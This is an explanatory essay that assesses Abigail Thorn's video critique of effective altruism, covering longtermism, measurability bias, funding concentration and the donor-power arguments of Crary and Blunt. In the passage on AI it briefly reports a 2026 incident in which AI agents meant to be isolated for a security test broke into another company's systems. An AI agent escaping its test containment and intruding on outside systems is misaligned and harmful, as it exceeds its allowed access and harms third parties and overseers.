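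Thorn's defenders make a better point when they say the passage stands apart from the rest of MacAskill's reasoning. One commenter said it comes "out of the blue". MacAskill argues that adding happy people makes the world better, and an opponent of abortion could easily use that claim. He adds that nobody is obliged to have children or to blame for not having them. As Wolfendale explains, MacAskill also has general reasons for respecting rights: free societies tend to go better, and we should be cautious because our moral theories might be wrong. These are real arguments against a ban, but they come from outside his population ethics, so a reader who accepts only the population ethics could still reach the conclusion Thorn fears.

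*Some Reflections* replies that a brief mention was enough because about 86% of people in Britain support abortion rights. However, MacAskill also promoted the book in the United States, where the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion less than two months before publication. He knew people would make the connection. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded that July, Tyler Cowen had asked him whether effective altruists should oppose abortion.

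Thorn could have asked for more than a warning about abortion. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, points out that a government could leave abortion and contraception alone and still encourage the "right" sort of people to have more children. MacAskill doesn't propose this, but his line on page 188 doesn't rule it out.

### Torres and artificial intelligence

Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, is much harsher. In *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (Current Affairs, 2023), published after the video, Torres warns that people can use promises of astronomical future value to excuse morally dubious behaviour. In a passage in *A Harmful Idea*, Torres also argues that for stronger longtermists, improving the world means creating as many people as possible.

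That is a reasonable worry about the total view, but a poor description of people who work on existential risk in general, since many of them are thinking about their own children. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they don't apply to Ord. Thorn twice warns that Torres goes too far, which fits her preference for Ord's book.

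Thorn is less careful about AI. In the Nebula viewer's paraphrase, she says a malicious AI won't spread uncontrolled through the internet, because complex programs need special hardware and we can just turn the AI off. But an AI can do harm over the internet without moving to new hardware, and an off switch only helps if someone notices the problem in time. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a security test broke into another company's systems.

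A YouTube commenter, MaxWattage, had the opposite worry, that AI will always obey its owners and make them ever richer and more powerful. That concern would have suited Thorn's theme better than the off switch. MacAskill partly shares it and told 80,000 Hours that advanced AI could concentrate enormous power in a single company or country.

### The debate since the video

Philosophers still disagree, mainly about whether creating happy people is good in itself, whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions over thousands of years, and how to treat tiny chances of enormous benefits. Oxford University Press published a large collection, *Essays on Longtermism*, in 2025. Greaves, who defends strong longtermism, edited it with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, one of the view's most persistent critics.

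The weaker claim, that we should take some care over the long-term future, is much less controversial, but it may not change much. Plant notes that we already have reason to worry about pandemics, wars and AI for the sake of people alive today. He thought AI had become a present concern in the year between the book's publication and his review. Longtermism makes the most practical difference when helping future people means doing less for people who need help now, and in those cases the disputed premises matter most.

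## Why Thorn thinks effective altruism suits the rich

Thorn's last chapter, "How Do We Change the World?", contains the argument behind her title. Pieced together from viewers' summaries and a few quoted lines, it goes like this:

1. Effective altruists prefer projects whose results they can count.
2. People can rarely count the results of systemic change in advance. (Systemic change means changing the laws, institutions or economic arrangements that produce a problem, as opposed to relieving its effects.)
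3. So effective altruists tend to fund small, short-term projects that leave the system alone.
4. Measurement can't settle everything, and where it runs out, people with business influence decide.
5. Meanwhile, giving makes the donors' wealth respectable, as philanthropy did in the 19th century, and deflects questions about how they got it.
6. So effective altruism suits people who already have money and influence.

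Measurability bias is the preference for countable results. A charity can hand out mosquito nets in 100 randomly chosen villages, leave another 100 without, and compare the number of malaria cases. Nobody can do the same with 100 countries and a new tax system. A funder who insists on that kind of evidence will choose the nets even if tax reform would do more good.

Thorn complains that MacAskill and Ord write a lot about progress but say almost nothing about who gets to define it. She asks who "gets seen as an expert" and "who decides what counts as evidence". According to one viewer, she thinks "business clout" decides these questions, which would explain why Westerners run so many of the movement's top-rated charities.

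### MrBeast and the thousand operations

MrBeast is Jimmy Donaldson, a YouTuber who films himself giving away large amounts of money. According to Current Affairs' *The Beast Within Capitalism* (2023), he had already built houses for homeless families and bought all the food in a grocery store for a food bank. A month before Thorn's video, he released one about paying to restore 1,000 people's sight. The video caused an argument, and the New Statesman linked his defence of it to effective altruism.

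Thorn doesn't call him an effective altruist. She imagines an effective altruist responding to his video by asking whether it isn't worth celebrating that a thousand people who were blind yesterday can see today. She objects that nobody has asked how to change the world. The operations don't address why people with treatable blindness had to wait for a YouTuber, and they do nothing for next year's patients. A disabled viewer, endlessxaura, made a different systemic point in the comments under Thorn's video, writing that many disabled people suffer because the world routinely fails to accommodate them.

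MrBeast is an especially good example for Thorn's argument about respectability, because advertising on his charity videos helps to pay for more of them. He is a weaker example of effective altruist reasoning, which would start with the cost of each operation and whether the patients would have had it anyway. Although he paid for operations himself, he had also asked a version of Thorn's question, wondering on Twitter why governments don't pay to cure treatable blindness.

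### Can you put a number on systemic change?

Expected value reasoning doesn't automatically favour small projects. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law that would save 1,000 lives a year for 20 years. (These numbers are invented.) Its expected value is:

$$0.10 \times 1{,}000 \times 20 = 2{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

At $5,000 a life, a good health charity would also save 2,000 people with that money. If the campaign has a 30% chance of success, it is three times as good as the charity, and if it has a 1% chance, it is a tenth as good. Nobody knows what the chance really is, and any bias comes from how funders treat that uncertainty.

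There is some evidence of this bias in animal charity. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary looked at the 2019 recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators, an effective altruist group. Of the eight recommended organisations that dealt with farmed animals, six worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming and two on structural change. The group said it was more confident in its assessments of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in its assessments of the long-term effects of efforts to change the system. This is the reasoning Thorn describes, though eight charities is a small sample.

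*Some Reflections* disputes her more general claim that effective altruists favour short-term, small-scale work. In 2019, only 28–32% of the most engaged members were clearly working on short-term, easily measured projects, although about 70% of funding went to near-term work. The funding split hasn't changed much since. Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that in 2025 about 50% went to global health, 10% to animal welfare, 5% to climate change and 30% to global catastrophic risks.

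In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that highly engaged respondents to the 2024 survey would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, 29.6% to near-term help for humans and 26.1% to near-term help for animals. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, which cover what members work on rather than what they would fund.

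Many effective altruists do support work that is hard to measure, which creates a problem for Thorn. She had just spent 15 minutes on longtermism, and effective altruists would hardly spend money on people who may live thousands of years from now if they refused to fund anything they couldn't measure. But longtermist work doesn't necessarily aim at systemic change, since someone can spend a career preparing for pandemics without wanting to change who owns what.

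The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which campaigns for limits on lead in paint, is a better counterexample. A lead paint ban is systemic change by the definition above, because it changes the law that allowed the poisoning, and researchers can check whether shops still sell the paint. *Some Reflections* also mentions the RESET Alcohol Initiative, which works on alcohol policy.

Thorn may want a bigger change than a lead paint ban, which does nothing about capitalism. In *Possible upcoming lefttube video about EA*, the first person to report on the video heard "a healthy dose" of calls to dismantle the system, along with a complaint that effective altruism legitimises capitalism. If Thorn wants to replace capitalism, measurability bias only partly explains why effective altruists don't pursue that goal. Many of them also doubt that it would make people better off, so she would have to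 argue with them about economics.

### The people who need help in the meantime

One Forum member complained that Thorn says nothing about trade-offs. Spending on systemic change can mean letting people die of preventable diseases now in the hope of saving more later. If the best health charities save a life for every $5,000, moving $100 million from them to political campaigns would mean 20,000 deaths that the charities could have prevented. The member accepted that this might be worth it, but thought that anyone who recommends it should state the trade-off and explain why it is acceptable.

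That is a serious omission, though people also suffer while they wait for reforms that nobody has funded. Schliesser points out that South Korea went from very poor to very wealthy within a generation, and that outside charity was not a main cause. He was answering the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who had complained that critics of effective altruism often offer no workable alternative.

South Korea shows that charity isn't the only way out of poverty, but its example doesn't help someone decide what to do with $5,000. Schliesser's other example is more useful because it involves political campaigns, which donors can pay for. Jeremy Bentham's 19th-century followers, who were also utilitarians, campaigned for education, free trade, open borders and representative government. Schliesser wonders whether effective altruists do so little of this because they recruit people who benefit from the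 way things are.

### What Anthony Kalulu's quotation shows

At 34:18 Thorn quotes an article by Anthony Kalulu, a Ugandan farmer who founded the Uganda Community Farm. In the article, which his website dates to December 2022, Kalulu wrote that there is "no chance" that people in abject poverty, if asked, would say an effective altruist charity had affected their lives more than traditional aid agencies had. Thorn adds that the movement's leaders "don't really want to talk about that". A Forum member who otherwise liked the video called this a particularly poor criticism.

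The member's main objection was about the movement's size. It spent only about $1 billion on global health in 2025, a record year, which is $1.25 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty. Governments spend far more on aid, so a randomly chosen poor person is much more likely to have heard of an older agency, regardless of which organisation does more good per dollar.

Mosquito nets are also easy to overlook when they work. If a net costs about $5, saving one life for $5,000 takes about 1,000 nets. The family whose child would have died doesn't know that a net prevented it, and the other families have nothing dramatic to report. Cash is more memorable, and in the Forum discussion *Effective altruism is worse than traditional philanthropy*, one member was confident that people who had received $1,000 from the charity GiveDirectly would say it had made a difference.

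Kalulu has a better argument about who chooses the projects. He says that in Busoga, his region of Uganda, a well-funded charity that effective altruists consider effective helps farmers grow maize, although every household that depends on maize is extremely poor. No charity supports sugarcane, but farmers in every village have taken it up. Poor families may grow maize because they can eat it, so this doesn't prove that maize causes poverty. But a trial comparing two ways of growing maize would not show that farmers should be growing something else.

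Kalulu wants donors to fund grassroots groups directly. He runs such a group, so his claims should be checked, but not ignored. Checking is expensive, though. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that there may be no point in spending $100,000 to study an organisation that could only use $50,000. Measurability bias therefore favours large organisations as well as simple projects. This could explain why so many charities on the recommended lists are Western-run, even without any business influence.

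Forum members also argued about how GiveWell compares saving a life with raising someone's income. Defenders pointed out that GiveWell had drawn on a survey of people in Africa. Another member replied that 70% of the weight came from donors and staff. A third member thought the survey might not change much, because about 35% of the people surveyed preferred saving lives to any amount of cash on offer. Thorn's question about who decides is fair even if the results would be similar, because the decision rests mostly with people in rich countries.

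### Are effective altruists rich?

"The Rich Have Their Own Ethics" could mean that effective altruists are rich, that their ethics excuses the rich, or that it gives the rich power. Thorn mostly argues the last two. She doesn't seem to mean that all effective altruists are rich, since she compares them to her own viewers.

One critic called the title "needlessly provocative" because most effective altruists aren't rich. The available evidence supports the critic. Respondents to the 2024 survey had a median age of 31, and 23% were students. About 70% were left-leaning and 4.5% right-leaning. The published results don't include income, and the latest donation figures are from 2020. People earning to give would presumably be among the richest members, but the median person in that group donated $2,000 that year, or 4.58% of their income.

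Effective altruists do tend to come from elite universities, and about 30% of those who named their university had attended one in the top 25. Most people with full-time jobs in Britain or America are rich by world standards, so in that sense the video's title applies to many of Thorn's viewers too.

### Does the ethics excuse the rich?

Táíwò and Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* gives an example of the excuse Thorn has in mind. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, said he would give away 99% of his $33 billion fortune before he died. He justified keeping the money for the time being by saying he could make more and donate more later. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to breaking American anti-money-laundering law.

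Under Singer's principle, nearly every billionaire does wrong by keeping so much money, so it doesn't really excuse Zhao. But it is much stricter about how people spend money than about how they make it. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued in 1889 that rich men should give away their fortunes before they died, and he paid for thousands of libraries. In 1892 his company cut wages at its Homestead steelworks and broke the union there. An ethics focused mainly on giving makes people like Carnegie look better than they are.

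Crary takes this criticism further than Thorn does. She argues that effective altruism has succeeded mainly because it is compatible with institutions that cause some of the suffering it addresses, and she calls this "moral corruption". Her evidence includes Singer's description of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as "the greatest effective altruists in human history". Crary (2024) later added that effective altruism attracts money partly because it rarely recommends social change.

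This can't be the whole explanation, because most rich people have shown little interest in effective altruism. If its ethics were so comfortable for billionaires, the movement wouldn't have had to rely so heavily on one couple for funding.

Crary also has a philosophical objection that doesn't seem to be in the video. Drawing on Philippa Foot, she argues that helping others is one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed. She thinks there is no neutral position outside these aims from which to work out what does the "most good". For example, a factory owner who owes his workers wages can't settle the debt by sending the money to a malaria charity, even if it saves lives.

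Effective altruists have replied to the complaint about systemic change by saying that, with better tools, they can assess collective action too. Crary thinks this misses the point because politics doesn't follow causal laws that would let anyone score a movement by its effects. Her argument about debts is persuasive, but this one goes too far. Activists constantly ask whether a strike or boycott will work. Crary herself says that welfare reforms might hasten the end of factory farming or help it survive, and anyone who cares which happens has to think about effects.

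### Does it give the rich power?

The funding figures are the best evidence for Thorn's thesis. Moore estimates that the movement's organisations directed about $2 billion to charities and other projects in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before. About 80% went through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, which still relies mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna. GiveWell has many donors, though, so this doesn't mean that 80% came from a few people. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) also suspected that such counts miss most of the funders who support similar charities.

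If donors have too much power, their spending should differ from what members want. The table compares the two. The categories don't match exactly, and the survey's published averages add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Cause | What members would give (2024) | All funding (2025) | Coefficient Giving (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term help for people (funding: global health) | 36.6% | about 50% | about 35% |
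| Longtermist causes (funding: catastrophic risks) | 35.0% | about 30% | about 50% |
| Animals | 24.3% | about 10% | about 10% |

Animals get less than half of what members would give them. Global health gets more than members would choose, so the money doesn't simply follow the interests of technology billionaires. Coefficient's influence is clearest in catastrophic risk, where it provides $500 million, half of its $1 billion, out of roughly $600 million for the whole field. If its main donors lost interest, most of that work would lose its funding.

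Táíwò and Stein warn that effective altruism could become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors", who can withdraw their money whenever they dislike what a charity does. They object that in 2021 Coefficient gave $80 million to work on risks from advanced AI and only $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. You can think the AI money was well spent and still worry that so few people made the decision.

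Moore expects a wave of new donors soon, including people from the AI company Anthropic, many of whom supported effective giving before they were wealthy. Their donations would make effective altruism less dependent on one couple, but probably more dependent on the AI industry.

### Why benevolent power is still a problem

In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, Blunt explains why this would matter even if the donors always chose well. He asks you to imagine a billionaire who offers you a much better life if you become his slave, and who promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on someone else's goodwill is only a privilege. Political philosophers call this kind of uncontrolled power domination.

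Blunt applies this to the Gates Foundation, which spends about $5 billion a year, roughly as much as Australia's aid budget. He accepts that it does good work and often acts faster than governments. But people say the same about dictators, and a country that removes its safeguards for a good ruler has no protection from the next one. He calls this the "despotism trap". He argues that the movement's rule against doing harm isn't enough, because no outsider has the power to enforce it.

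Crary mainly objects to capitalism and the moral theory that accommodates it. Blunt's argument would still apply to someone who had earned a fortune without harming anybody. It is also easier for effective altruists to act on, because Blunt recommends checks and balances like those Cremer proposed, while Crary thinks they would have to abandon their principles.

The comparison with slavery is too strong for most charity, since a village can refuse mosquito nets. It fits better when a health ministry depends on one foundation. Government aid has the same problem, since the people who relied on American foreign aid had no vote when the United States cut it in 2025. Blunt's principle implies that recipients should have some control over public aid as well.

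*Some Reflections* replies to Thorn that most longtermists are trying to make sure there is a future at all, and leave its shape to others. Ord's book proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would take its time to decide what to do. MacAskill doubts that this will happen but considers it an ideal worth approximating. The proposal answers the charge that longtermists want to design the future themselves, but not Blunt's objection, because a few donors still decide which dangers to work on now, and a plan to consult everyone later doesn't limit them.

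### How the video closes

Thorn declines to tell viewers whether to join the movement. At the end, she asks whether we should work within existing structures or overthrow them, and she leaves that for viewers to decide too. One Forum member took her to mean that the answer depends on viewers' other philosophical and moral commitments.

The critic who disliked the title was not very convinced by this neutrality, arguing that Thorn had spent much of the video presenting effective altruists as conservative capitalists and techno-utopians. The complaint is fair about the framing, because calling effective altruism the ethics of the rich is already taking a side, especially when most effective altruists are not rich. But Thorn can criticise a movement and still let people decide for themselves whether to join it.

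Her last question is harder to defend because it offers only two options. Another member wished she had said that we should overthrow oppressive structures as soon as possible and use the existing ones to reduce suffering until then. On that view, a donor could pay for eye operations this year and support a campaign to make the government pay for them.
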